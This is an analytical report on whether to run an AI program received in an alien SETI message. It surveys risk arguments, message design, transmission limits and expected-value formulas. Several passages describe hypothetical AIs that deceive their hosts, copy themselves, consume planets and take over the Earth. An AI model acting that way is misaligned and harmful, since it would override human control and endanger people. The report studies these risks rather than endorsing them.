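# Whether to run an AI found in an alien message

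## The question and the argument that raised it

Suppose astronomers receive a message from a distant civilisation, and part of it is a computer program for an artificial intelligence. Nobody can question the program's makers, who may be millions of light years away. Humanity can run the program, keep a copy without running it, or destroy every copy it has. No such message has arrived, and perhaps none ever will. But people who study the long-term risks of AI have written a small literature on the case, because it lets them compare an AI that humans have yet to build, and may fail to control, with one that aliens have already built.

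The message would come through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI. The field began in 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison calculated that human radio transmitters were becoming just powerful enough for receivers like ours to detect across interstellar distances. Other civilizations might therefore already be transmitting, and the astronomer Frank Drake soon began listening for them at Green Bank Observatory. Most SETI is passive, meaning it listens but does not transmit. Deliberate transmission, known as active SETI or METI, has caused far more worry because it could tell hostile aliens that we exist. The received program is a problem for passive SETI, since listening does not reveal us to aliens but the danger begins when somebody on Earth runs the code.

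Alexey Turchin (2018), in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, describes what such a message would probably contain: a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, plans for a simple computer, the code to run on it, and bait, meaning a reason for the receivers to go ahead. Only the code is essential, and the rest is there to explain that it is code and to persuade someone to run it.

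In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) imagine a message that claims to come from friends and offers the library of the galaxy, packed into an AI that will learn the reader's language and answer questions. They argue that nobody can certify a complex message as safe, so the receivers can only destroy it or accept the risk. They advise reading it, because they judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large. But receivers can also store the program and decide later, which is the only choice that keeps the others open. Running a capable AI is probably irreversible. Destroying the message may be less final, since a sender who wants an audience will repeat the broadcast, and anyone with a suitable antenna can then record it again.

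### Two meanings of "friendly"

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not want. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI with a trivial goal and enough ability to use everything within reach to achieve it. Alignment is the work of preventing this, and a civilisation clever enough to build a powerful AI, whether human or alien, may not be clever enough to align it. An alien message could therefore come from a thriving civilisation or from an AI that has replaced its makers.

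A faithful AI, by contrast, pursues what its makers wanted, which leaves open how it treats anybody else. Turchin notes that the cells of a fox are friendly to one another, yet the fox hunts mice. He is making a point about whole civilisations, but the comparison also fits here. If the makers wanted territory, an AI that served them perfectly would take the Earth more thoroughly than a botched one might.

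Writers on the subject use the word "friendly" in two senses, which lead to different arguments. The good outcome Turchin considers is a friendly AI sent by altruists in space, who know that most young civilisations destroy themselves and want to prevent it. That AI would be friendly in the sense that it is kind to us and rescues us, and success would mean that humans survive. The most philosophically interesting argument on the subject uses the other sense, which requires much more.

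### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made that argument in a 2018 essay about SETI on his blog. He supposed that humanity is likely to build misaligned AI. In that case, he wrote, an alien message could be a "hail Mary", a desperate last attempt to avoid losing. The outcome is bad if the aliens built a misaligned AI, but if they built a friendly one, humans should be happy for it to take over the Earth, because humans might have been in the aliens' place. He concluded that SETI might do some good if humanity's situation looks worse than average with respect to alignment.

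The argument is only a few lines long, and each part of it does some work.

Christiano does not play down the bad case, but his opening supposition makes the loss smaller. A civilisation that expects to lose its future to its own misaligned AI gives up less by gambling on an alien one than a civilisation that expects to do well. Someone who thinks humanity will probably align its AI can therefore accept every other step of the argument and still decline to run the program. Matthew Barnett took roughly this position in a 2022 survey of the dangers of passive SETI. He was inclined to expect alignment to go fairly well by default, which left the point "somewhat moot" for him, though he could see why others would prefer to gamble.

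In Christiano's good case, the AI takes over the Earth. He considers this good because a civilisation that solved the alignment problem gets the future it wanted, in our part of space as well as its own. He does not describe the AI as curing diseases or sparing anyone. This shows that "friendly" in his essay means faithful to the AI's makers. If he had meant kind to humans, he would not have needed a special reason for humans to welcome the AI. The reason he gives is that we might have been in the makers' place, which is a reason to be glad at somebody else's success.

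The comparison with the average comes from the same idea. If an alien success counts for as much as a human one, a receiver should prefer whichever AI is more likely to be faithful to somebody, the one in the message or the one at home. Assuming that the senders are a fair sample of those who tried, which is a large assumption, a civilisation gains by running the AI in the message if its own prospects are worse than average, but not if they are merely average.

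Christiano acknowledged that his analysis depends on a cooperative stance towards aliens, which counts their success as a gain worth promoting. He said that whether this stance is correct is a complicated question, and he named two possible grounds for it. The first is the moral argument that behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which civilisation will turn out to be theirs, we are as likely to be them as us. The second is acausal trade, a kind of mutual benefit between parties who can never communicate, which he introduced as a "weird thing" and then described as relatively likely. He did not develop either ground in the passage. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on decision theory, replied in the same year that the moral ground was not very compelling and that the other depended on doubtful assumptions about how aliens reason.

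The passage as Dai quoted it in 2018 contains a sentence that is missing from the version Barnett quoted four years later. In that sentence, Christiano says that the most important consideration, the "first order term", is probably "growing the pie by enabling intelligence to access more of the universe". Barnett's version goes straight from the complicated question to the two grounds, and most later readers will have seen that version.

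The extra sentence bases the cooperative stance mainly on how much of the universe intelligent beings get to use, and only secondarily on which of them use it. Without that sentence, the stance looks like a matter of generosity or bargaining, in which we hand our region of space to strangers for reasons of fairness or strategy. The added reason is easier to accept than self-sacrifice, but it depends on a factual claim that the shorter version lacks, namely that running the program would increase the total amount used. This is far from obvious, because a misaligned AI of human origin would presumably also spread through space, so our region may be occupied even if the aliens never use it.

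Christiano took a similar attitude from the sender's side a little later. *Sending a message to the future* (Christiano, 2018) proposes leaving carefully chosen messages for another intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after humans had killed themselves off. He roughly estimates that a programme costing about $10 million could reduce the badness of extinction events not caused by AI by about one part in 300. The beneficiaries would not be human and could never repay anyone, so the estimate makes sense only to someone who already believes that another civilisation's success would make up for much of what was lost with ours.

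### From trap to last resort

Earlier writers had mostly treated the received program as a trap. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 British television serial and a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, scientists receive plans for a computer and a program to run on it. The computer produces a genetic code, from which the scientists grow a young woman, Andromeda. She and the computer then develop advanced technology for the military. The scientists' early suspicions give way to greed for what the computer can provide. Eventually the main characters understand that the computer is hostile and destroy it.

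The roboticist Hans Moravec retold the danger without the romance in *Mind Children* (1988). His program promises its hosts new opportunities, deceives them, multiplies, and uses up the planet to send copies of itself to further victims. Turchin compares this horrible but plausible behaviour to the way a virus or a digger wasp lives. In Carl Sagan's gentler *Contact*, the message holds plans for a transport machine, not an AI. The characters discuss the danger and decide that aliens would have simpler ways of destroying life on Earth.

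In all these stories, humanity is doing all right before the message comes. If the scientists don't build the machine, life continues as before, so they only have to decide whether the senders mean harm. Once people began to think that humanity might well destroy itself with its own AI, they could no longer assume that not running the program was safe.

Turchin makes this change within a single article. Nearly all of it is about danger, and he proposes a rule that no one should run any computer program described in an alien message. Towards the end he allows an exception. If humanity lacks confidence in its ability to make a safe AI, and also sees signs of an approaching catastrophe, then starting an alien AI that claims to be benevolent "may be our best hope for survival". He supports this with a short calculation of survival odds. He had already raised the possibility of a rescue before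 2018, in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*. Unlike Christiano's argument, his exception depends on the hope that the AI will save us.

Barnett's survey brought Christiano's version to many readers who had not seen the original. He also wrote the first draft of a video script for a general audience, *Could a single alien message destroy us*, which left out the hail Mary. In the script's thought experiment, 90 per cent of alien civilisations are friendly, but meeting one of the other 10 per cent might be so terrible that humanity would do better to stop listening until it has grown up. A reader commented that, since AI already endangers us, a 10 per cent chance that a message is unfriendly is not obviously a reason to leave it unread, when a friendly one could protect us from our other risks. Both arguments accept the 10 per cent figure but differ over what happens to humanity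 if it does nothing. The script's advice depends on humanity having time to grow up.

Miller and Turchin (2025) repeat the argument in *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*. They say we should normally avoid all alien signals but, like Christiano, they make an exception if we expect to create a paperclip maximiser ourselves, in which case listening becomes a plausible last-ditch gamble. They keep this option open for humanity even though their main proposal is that we transmit a warning to others about the danger of listening.

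The rescue version of the argument needs a message that is probably kind, a humanity that is probably doomed, and not much else. Christiano's version asks less of the aliens, who have only to have succeeded on their own terms, and more of us. It depends on all of the following:

1. A working AI program can reach Earth, and a reasonable share of those who send one have an AI that is faithful to them.

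2. Humanity's own chance of building a faithful AI is poor, and poorer than the chance that the received program is one.

3. The future that a faithful alien AI would bring about is worth a good deal by our lights, even with no humans in it, and worth more than whatever would become of our region of space after a human failure. If the sentence about growing the pie carries the weight, running the program must also add to what intelligent beings can use, and not merely change who uses it.

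4. There is a sound reason, moral or strategic, for humans to act on that worth when the cost may be their own planet.

5. The reason applies to this particular sender, although we do not know whether the sender would have done the same for us.

6. Running the program is better than storing it until we know more, and somebody has the standing to make that choice for everyone else.

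## Whether a working program could reach us and who would send it

A program is useful only to someone who has a machine to run it on and knows what its instructions mean. An alien sender cannot assume that we share its languages, file formats or types of computer. The sender has to explain all of this in the message, and will probably never learn whether anybody understood it.

### Teaching a stranger to run a program

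In one scheme Turchin describes, the sender builds a beacon that is plainly artificial and visible from very far away. An example is a star inside a Dyson sphere, a shell of energy collectors that can dim the star's light in a pattern. The beacon carries almost no information, but astronomers who look more closely at that patch of sky will find a much weaker radio transmitter sending ones and zeros. Astronomers have already responded as this plan requires, by checking the star KIC 8462852 for radio signals after it was found to dim in a strange, irregular way.

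The binary message begins with pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with one repeated marker at the end of each line and another at the end of each frame. Turchin thinks pictures are a safe choice because eyes have evolved independently on Earth 50 to 100 times. He also expects anyone who can build a radio receiver to recognise a photograph of a transistor or a capacitor, which seems optimistic, since alien parts might not resemble ours. If the recipients do recognise the parts, they can learn to read circuit diagrams from photographs of parts shown beside their symbols. The message then gives the diagram of a very simple computer.

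The computer can be simple because of work Alan Turing did in the 1930s. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a short table of rules. He showed that a single machine of this kind can carry out any computation that any other can, given enough time and tape. Turchin counts four to six commands in the simplest versions and a few tens of transistors in the circuit. Nobody would have to build one, because a programmer could write an emulator, which makes an ordinary computer behave like the simple one, and load the alien code into that. The first part of the code might then set up a faster machine inside the slow one.

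Other message designs use no pictures. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for talking to aliens using only radio pulses. It starts from numbers and introduces the signs for equality and addition through many examples. CosmicOS, a later design, has only four symbols, and its receivers come to understand it mainly by running it. A sender who only wanted to get an AI running could start with the first fifty prime numbers, followed by a short program that computes primes. The receivers would know what the program should produce, so they could try different meanings for each instruction until the output matched. A few more programs like it would settle most of the remaining doubts about the language, and the sender could then end the message with the AI.

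Readers of Turchin's earlier article tried this on a small scale. One posted lines written in four symbols, without explanation, to teach equality, arithmetic and then harder notation. Another decoded enough to point out two mistakes, which the first reader admitted. The test was weak because both were humans who had learned the same mathematics at school. A third objected that he would look for a natural cause of such a pattern before assuming that aliens write numbers as we do.

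World of Weird Things' *how not to download a sinister alien a.i* (2010) makes the sceptical case at more length. Our computers can interpret binary signals only because engineers spent decades agreeing on standards, which aliens don't know. A simple hello might take years to decipher, and our species might be extinct before we could start on instructions for an AI. This objection is strong if the aliens meant the signal only for one another. It also defeats the idea of a virus that infects our computers with no human help. Supercluster recounts that Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory worried about such a virus. Programmers answered him that computers keep data apart from programs and that nobody can guess the structure of a programming language they have never seen. But the objection is much weaker if the sender devotes most of the message to lessons in how to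 read it.

A commenter in *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?* raised a related doubt, that programmers have to tailor code to its hardware and that an alien AI would surely have bugs. Emulating a simple computer solves much of this, because the emulated computer behaves identically everywhere and the sender can test the program on the same machine the receiver will use.

A receiver has to learn only a handful of commands to run the AI, but has to learn a language and a good deal about alien life to understand its makers' account of who they are and what they want. Humans might therefore have a working AI long before they had any idea who made it.

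### How much a message can hold

Radio noise will damage some of the message, and repetition is the remedy most obvious to a stranger. Turchin suggests a loop lasting less than a year, sent at about 100 bits a second. A year at that rate carries about 3.2 gigabits, or 0.4 gigabytes. (He gives a more cautious figure of one gigabit.) Errors matter more in code than in a picture, because one wrong bit can ruin a program, but repetition works well against random errors. If noise flips one bit in every hundred, a receiver who records the loop thirteen times and takes the majority value for each bit has about a 5 per cent chance of any mistake in the 3.2 gigabits.

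The program's size is a harder problem. A large language model may have a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. At two bytes each, they come to 16 trillion bits, which would take about 5,000 years to send at 100 bits a second. No receiver would wait that long for the message to repeat. A sender with more power could transmit a million bits a second and finish in about six months, but every increase in speed uses energy that could have sent the signal farther.

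The usual reply is that the sender need not transmit a finished mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used the term "seed AI" for a minimal program that can learn and improve itself while keeping its original goal. Turchin guesses that one might be only hundreds of kilobytes. He compares it to a human baby, whose brain he estimates grows from about 15 megabytes of genetic information. At 100 bits a second, 300 kilobytes would take under seven hours to send and 15 megabytes about two weeks.

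Nobody has written a seed AI of that size, and the comparison with a baby leaves out what the baby gets from its surroundings. A small learning program reduces the number of bits the sender must transmit, but the receiver needs more computing power because its machines must do the learning. The program would also learn from human data, which would help it become capable on Earth but wouldn't teach it what its makers wanted, so the message has to include that. One of Turchin's readers suspected that a friendly set of goals would not compress into a few hundred kilobytes, and the same doubt applies to any goals as complicated as a civilisation's. It is therefore easier to fit an AI with a trivial goal into a short message than one that faithfully pursues its makers' goals. Turchin replied that the program could download more material later, which would help a patient sender of either kind of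 AI.

In Turchin's most extravagant design, a civilisation sends its message without radio by building Dyson spheres around a billion of its galaxy's stars. The pattern of dark and bright stars makes a picture that others can see from billions of light years away. Turchin estimates that the picture could hold around a gigabyte. If each star is either dark or bright, it would hold one gigabit, an eighth as much, but that is still plenty for a seed AI.

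### When a signal outruns its sender

Aliens who can travel between stars have less reason to send a message. If their ships moved almost as fast as light, they would arrive soon after the message, and the program in it would hardly matter.

Suppose a civilisation starts to spread in all directions at speed *s* and starts to broadcast at the same moment. Its signal travels at the speed of light, *c*. At any later time, the settled region and the region the signal has reached are spheres with the same centre, and their radii are in the ratio *s/c*. Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so the civilisation has settled a fraction (*s/c*)³ of the volume its signal has reached. The rest is a shell in which young civilisations can hear the aliens but have not yet met them.

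| Speed of expansion | Share already settled | Share in the outer shell | Signal's lead at 100 million light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 12.5% | 87.5% | 100 million years |
| 0.8*c* | 51.2% | 48.8% | 25 million years |
| 0.9*c* | 72.9% | 27.1% | 11 million years |
| 0.99*c* | 97.0% | 3.0% | 1 million years |

Barnett, who used this geometry in his 2022 survey, prints 28.1 per cent for the shell at 0.9*c*, a small slip for 27.1.

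These shares measure how much a sender could gain by broadcasting, not the odds that we are in a shell. Turchin pointed out that aliens who settle a region have probably destroyed or prevented any civilisation like ours inside it, so we could only find ourselves outside. If we are within range of such aliens, then, we are in the shell.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, studied how a civilisation might spread between galaxies and found that the difficulty lies in slowing down on arrival. Probes that brake with fusion rockets could travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and probes that brake with coilguns, a kind of electromagnetic gun, could reach 99 per cent. Christiano thought these calculations made fast travel more likely but didn't settle the question, because a project of that size probably has difficulties that nobody has foreseen. He suggested a roughly 10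 per cent chance that expansion is slower than two thirds of the speed of light, and a 30 per cent chance that it is slower than nine tenths. He conceded that his first estimate had been too pessimistic about fast travel.

Even a wide shell may contain few suitable targets for a broadcaster. A probe can make use of any star system it reaches, but a radio message needs a receiver who has radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of its own. In our case, that stage looks likely to last less than 150 years. Several of Turchin's readers concluded that anyone serious about expanding would just send probes. Others answered that an expander could do both, since a broadcast takes few resources compared with an intergalactic fleet and might stop a rival from developing in the fleet's path. The broadcast would also warn any rival that was already advanced.

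Turchin accepts that his scenario needs special conditions. In one version, AI never becomes very powerful, nobody travels between stars, and many civilisations in our galaxy influence one another by radio. In the other, AI is powerful but ships reach only 0.1 to 0.5*c*, and the great civilisations are about 100 million light years apart. Most young civilisations must also die out, since otherwise one of them would have begun expanding much closer to us. Turchin infers that the arrival of such a message would itself be evidence that civilisations at our stage usually die out.

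### An empty sky

The best-known model of how alien civilisations spread comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it occupies and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it. Their evidence for grabby aliens is that humans seem to have appeared very early in the history of the universe.

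Hanson and colleagues assume that life had to get through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* grows as *T* to the power *n*. With *n* = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so advanced life should mostly appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. They calculate that over 99 per cent of it would appear after today, unless *n* is below 3 and no planet stays suitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early date by arguing that grabby civilisations will fill the universe long before advanced life can develop on those late planets, so a civilisation like ours can only appear early.

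The model has only three parameters: the power *n*, how often grabby civilisations arise, and how fast they expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby aliens already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that each civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. They infer the expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby aliens. If the aliens expanded slowly, their regions should look large in our sky. If they expand at more than about three quarters of the speed of light, anyone near enough to see them has probably been overrun already, and most surviving observers see nothing.

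The grabby civilisations model is mostly discouraging about our chances of receiving a program. Fast expansion thins the shell around a grabby civilisation where its signals have arrived but its colonists haven't, and the empty sky suggests that we aren't in one. The model also leaves little hope of a quiet civilisation nearby. Suppose grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones that last a million years on average. For us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in ten thousand quiet civilisations can become grabby. Most potential senders are therefore grabby civilisations very far away.

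Hanson and colleagues do allow that settled regions might look only slightly different from the rest of space, and that we haven't noticed. We could then infer nothing about speed from the empty sky. Barnett saw that the danger of passive SETI depends heavily on this possibility, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) has since argued for something like it. It argues that the lack of visible galaxy-wide civilisations shows that loud ones are rare or absent, but doesn't rule out machines that spread quietly. That may be right, but aliens who go unnoticed because they are quiet would not send us a program, since anyone who broadcasts wants an audience.

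### Would we already have noticed?

In his 2018 post *Weird question*, Christiano imagined a civilisation halfway across the observable universe using a galaxy's resources to get our attention. It doesn't know where we are or when we will look, so its beacon must be visible from every direction and run for a few billion years. He asked whether we would already have found the beacon interesting enough to point a telescope at, and asked the same question for a thousand galaxies' resources and for a thousandth of one galaxy's. He guessed the answer was probably "definitely", and offered $100 for a convincing answer, rising by 10 per cent a day up to $10,000.

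Entrants to *Weird question* proposed merging giant black holes, setting off synchronized stellar explosions, and seeding stars with elements that don't belong there so that their light would look impossible. In the most useful contribution, Wei Dai calculated that aliens who could turn matter entirely into energy, perhaps by using small black holes, would have about a thousand times more energy available than aliens who relied on fusion. Converting a thousandth of the Milky Way's mass over 10 billion years would produce a light about 54 times as bright as the whole galaxy. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which catalogues galaxies and quasars billions of light years away, should have detected that, though it had covered only 35 per cent of the sky.

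The radio figures are even better, but a detectable beacon might still go unnoticed. The same budget, spread over a wide band of radio frequencies, would produce a signal that reaches us from 10 billion light years away about 600 times stronger than the faintest sources in a survey covering 82 per cent of the sky. Natural radio sources of similar strength are common enough that one more might not stand out, and the survey could not fix positions well enough to match a source with anything visible. A pattern of several beacons would be harder to miss.

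Christiano decided there were probably no unobserved aliens worth looking for. A thousandth of a galaxy is a trivial amount for a civilisation that owns many, and somebody who thought the project worthwhile would surely have devoted a whole galaxy to it. He closed the contest and said he planned to give $100 each to Armstrong and the entrant who had done the survey calculations.

The result covers only senders who spend freely and want to be seen by everyone. James and Gregory Benford, who have written about what beacons would cost, are wary of what they call the "Altruistic Alien argument", the assumption that aliens will transmit without regard to expense and make everything easy for us. They expect a cheaper beacon, which might pulse at the rate of a pulsar and be distinguishable from one only by some oddity in the pulses. Astronomers could easily have recorded such a beacon and classified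 it as a natural object.

Barnett also suggests that a sender who wants its program run might prefer us not to receive it too soon, though he admits the idea comes close to straining belief. Karl Jansky first detected radio waves from space in the early 1930s, when nobody had a computer that could run an AI. If he had found a message, humans would have had decades to study it and agree on what to do. A clever sender might therefore design a signal that only a civilisation with fast computers could detect.

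### Who sends

The next step in Christiano's argument concerns the kind of sender, which Turchin thinks selection determines. Suppose a civilisation is infected with a self-copying program like the one Moravec described, which uses most of the available energy to transmit itself. Humans spend less than a million dollars a year on messages to aliens, or about one part in a hundred million of their resources. Turchin concludes that an infected civilisation sends about ten million times more than a healthy one. If the galaxy held ten million healthy civilisations and one infected one, we would be equally likely to hear from either kind.

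The ratio of ten million is based on spending by a single planet that has barely begun sending messages, and Turchin assumes that older civilisations will spend no larger share of their resources. His earlier estimate used spending on listening instead of sending and gave a ratio of one million. If a rich and generous civilisation spent a thousandth of its resources on broadcasts and an infected one spent a tenth, the ratio would be only a hundred.

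On the other hand, counting signals sent understates the advantage of a powerful transmitter. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, points out that the first examples astronomers find of something are often unusual. For example, the first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbited a pulsar, but only eight of the 6,052 known by December 2025 do. He argues that the first alien civilisation we detect will probably be unusually loud, and perhaps in a brief or final phase of its existence. A source *L* times as bright is visible √*L* times as far away, and therefore throughout a volume *L*³ᐟ² times as large. If civilisations are loud for only a millionth of their combined lifetimes, the loud phases will still account for most detections if they are more than 10,000 times as bright as the quiet ones. By the same rule, ten million times the power in a single transmitter would give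 Turchin's infected civilisation about 30 billion times the audience, at least over distances where listeners are evenly spread and the expansion of space doesn't matter.

How long a signal lasts affects our chance of detecting it, as does its brightness. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) concludes that any trace of alien technology detectable in our galaxy today has most likely lasted more than a million years, and that a good share of these traces may come from extinct civilisations. An AI that cares only about broadcasting would produce a bright, long-lasting signal, and an automatic transmitter left behind by senders who had hoped to help might do the same.

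Turchin's altruists would fit that description, and they may not be rare. One commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us* suspected that friendly messages are quite common, since civilisations in our position might commit to sending only those. But a faithful AI could have a reason to broadcast even if its makers weren't kind. If they wanted more of the universe arranged to their taste, it would send out copies of itself for the same reason a paperclip maximiser would. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* predicts that a misaligned superintelligence from Earth would spread by radio because no ship can travel as fast as light, and the same reasoning applies to a faithful one. Turchin's distinction between "infected" and "healthy" is therefore different from the one between "misaligned" and "faithful", because a program that overruns its hosts may be doing what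 its first makers intended.

The program could still lose its makers' purpose as it passes from one civilisation to the next. Turchin calculates that civilisations 100 million light years apart could pass a message on about fifty times in 5 billion years. A version that uses all its resources to send copies will leave more of them than one that uses some for its makers' goals. If it leaves twice as many each time, it will be about a thousand times as common after ten rounds. This requires the program's goals to change during copying, which may never happen, because digital copies can be exact and a capable AI would have good reason to check them.

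The absence of strong signals from many sources is also some evidence against the most prolific senders. Turchin himself notes that selection among self-copying messages should have filled the sky with such signals. Any message we find now will be one that every earlier search missed, which makes a sender that transmits weakly or sparingly more likely than the raw ratios suggest.

### The chance that matters

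All this affects *q*, the chance that the received AI is faithful. The rate at which civilisations in general manage to align their AI may be a poor guide to *q*, because we can only receive a program from a civilisation that sent one loudly enough for us to pick it up.

Let *a* be the share of powerful AIs that are faithful to their makers, and let *r* be how many times more often we would detect a program from an unfaithful AI than from a faithful one. Then

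*q* = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*).

If half of all AIs are faithful and both sorts send equally, *q* is one half. If the unfaithful ones are ten times as prominent, *q* falls to 9 per cent, and if they are ten million times as prominent, it falls to one in ten million. Even when nine AIs out of ten are faithful, *q* is only 47 per cent if the unfaithful ones are ten times as prominent. If half of all AIs are faithful and the faithful ones are ten times as prominent, *q* is 91 per cent.

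Christiano's rule that a civilisation with worse than average prospects should run the program assumes that *r* is about 1. Turchin's ratio can't replace that figure, because it compares compulsive senders with civilisations like ours, which sends greetings and pictures but no AI. We would need to know how many faithful AIs want to spread by radio, and nobody has good evidence on that. A faithful AI and a misaligned one have similar reasons to expand, but the misaligned one has simpler goals, which fit more easily into a short message, and perhaps fewer other uses for its energy. I would guess that *r* is somewhat above 1, but I am extremely uncertain, and it would change if senders came to expect receivers to run whatever arrives.

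### How likely is any of this?

Turchin and Barnett have both tried to put a number on the danger. Turchin multiplied six guesses:

- 10 per cent that aliens exist within communicating range
- 90 per cent that a program of this kind is technically possible
- 50 per cent that civilisations able to send one lie within reach
- 50 per cent that we find the signal while we are still vulnerable
- 90 per cent that the attack then succeeds
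- 80 per cent that success means human extinction

The product is 1.62 per cent. He rounded it to about 1 per cent for this century and thought the estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten.

Barnett's figure is lower and covers a much longer period. He was about 99 per cent confident that at least one of the reassuring arguments, such as those from near-light-speed travel or the missing beacon, makes the risk minimal. If they all fail, he put the chance that SETI directly causes human extinction within the next thousand years at 10 to 20 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, an estimate he called highly non-robust. The 2026 case for quiet expansion weakens his reassuring argument from the empty sky but does not help explain the missing beacon.

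Both figures estimate the risk before any message has arrived. A confirmed message containing code would show that aliens exist, that they chose to broadcast and that their ships did not reach us before their signal. That would remove most of the grounds for Barnett's 99 per cent. Anyone deciding whether to run the program would therefore have to use *q* rather than the 0.1 per cent.

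## Weighing the program against humanity's own chances

Whoever decides whether to run the AI has to compare *q*, the chance that it is faithful, with humanity's own prospects. An AI with an even chance of being faithful would be worth running for a civilisation that was sure to fail alone, but running it would be reckless for one that was doing well. Christiano and Turchin made this comparison in words. This report adds symbols to make it easier to see which assumptions matter most.

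Let *p* be the chance that humanity's future goes well if nobody runs the program. Count human success as 1 and human failure, for now, as 0. On the same scale, let *v* be the worth to us of the future that a faithful alien AI would bring about, and *h* the worth of an unfaithful one's. Leaving the program alone then has an expected worth of *p*. Running it brings *v* with probability *q* and *h* otherwise, so running it is better if

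*qv* + (1 − *q*)*h* > *p*.

If *v* is greater than *h*, this is the same as

*q* > (*p* − *h*) / (*v* − *h*).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of faithfulness. If an alien success counts as much as a human one (*v* = 1) and an unfaithful AI's future is worth nothing (*h* = 0), the break-even chance is *p*. This is Christiano's rule of preferring whichever AI is more likely to be faithful to somebody.

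### From desperate to hopeful

In Turchin's example, 99 per cent of young civilisations die out, so humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving alone, and the received AI is equally likely to save us or kill us. Turchin calculates that running it makes our survival fifty times as likely. Here *p* is 0.01, *q* is 0.5, *v* is 1 and *h* is 0, and the program would still be worth running if its chance of saving us were only 2 per cent.

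The gain is fiftyfold only because humanity's chance alone is put at 1 per cent. If that chance were 50 per cent, running the same AI would add nothing, and if it were 90 per cent, running the AI would lower our chance by 40 percentage points. The 50 per cent chance assigned to the AI is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, where Turchin argues that dangerous senders will greatly outnumber safe ones among the signals we could detect.

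For a middling receiver, with *p* = 0.2, *v* = 0.5 and *h* = 0, the break-even chance is 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent. The alien AI must be twice as likely to succeed as humanity, because its success is worth half as much to us. An unfaithful AI might be worse than nothing, for instance if it created huge numbers of suffering minds as a by-product. With *h* = −0.1, the break-even chance rises to 0.3/0.6, or 50 per cent.

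This small change in *h* matters much more to a desperate civilisation. With *p* = 0.01 and *v* = 0.5, lowering *h* from 0 to −0.1 raises the break-even chance from 2 per cent to 18 per cent. Even people who expect to lose everything still have something to lose if the AI could make things worse than extinction.

A receiver who is hopeful enough about humanity that *p* is at least as large as *v* has nothing to gain by running the program. If *p* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.5, for example, the formula gives a break-even chance of 160 per cent, which is impossible. Even an AI that was certain to be faithful would bring a future worth 0.5, when humanity could expect 0.8 by itself.

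All of this assumes that people should maximise expected worth, but many would rather be cautious. Schneier (2018), in *Malware from Space*, quotes Hippke and Learned's conclusion that risk-averse receivers would need to destroy a complex message. That is good advice if life is safe without the message. But Schneier, a computer security expert, added that he thought we were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs, and anyone who agrees with him faces a risk whether or not they run the program. In the middling case, with *h* = 0 and *q* exactly 40 per cent, refusing leaves an 80 per cent chance of ending with nothing, while running the program leaves a 60 per cent chance. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid that outcome would run it. If *h* is negative, a cautious person would refuse, because only the program could then bring about the worst outcome.

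### Survival or success

The two senses of "friendly" give *v* and *q* different meanings. In Turchin's example, success means that humans survive, and *q* is the chance that the AI is kind to us. Setting *v* at 1 is then fairly natural, since rescued humans could have their own future, though that future might be worth less if the AI stayed in charge. In Christiano's version, *q* is only the chance that the AI is faithful, and *v* depends on how much we value a future that may have no humans in it.

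A gamble that looks good by Christiano's measure could still be bad for people now alive. Suppose *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.6, *v* is 0.5 and *h* is 0. Running the program is then worth 0.3 and refusing is worth 0.2, so the inequality favours running it. But if only one faithful alien AI in four would spare the humans it found, and no unfaithful one would, the chance that people survive is 15 per cent if they run the program and at least 20 per cent if they don't. Someone who cared only about their own family would therefore refuse to run it, even though someone who cared about the long-term future of our region of space would accept.

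People alive today would also lose time. Even if humans will eventually build an AI that destroys them, they may have years before it does, whereas the received program could act soon after somebody started it. A woman who was sure that humanity would fail in twenty years would still give up twenty years of her own and her children's lives for the success of strangers. Turchin leaves this out of his example, which covers only whether humanity survives in the end.

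*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, which repeats Christiano's argument, doesn't separate the outcome in which the alien AI saves us from the one in which it doesn't. It first suggests that a message from aliens who solved alignment might be our only way to avoid extinction. It then argues that from behind a veil of ignorance we might prefer having their AI dominate the Earth to being destroyed by our own. People would prefer to be rescued even without a veil of ignorance, so they need that argument only if the AI won't save them and they are looking for another reason to run it.

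According to the same passage, if the aliens' AI turns out to be misaligned, we were doomed regardless. This amounts to setting *p* and *h* both at 0, in which case any chance of faithfulness is enough. But the premise is only that we *expect* to build a paperclip maximiser, and people can expect something without being certain of it. If they are 80 per cent sure, running a misaligned alien AI forfeits the 20 per cent chance that they would not have built one.

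### Estimates of humanity's chances

The decision therefore depends heavily on *p*, and informed people disagree widely about its value. Barnett was hopeful enough about humanity's own chances to see little reason to risk running the program, while others think failure is nearly certain.

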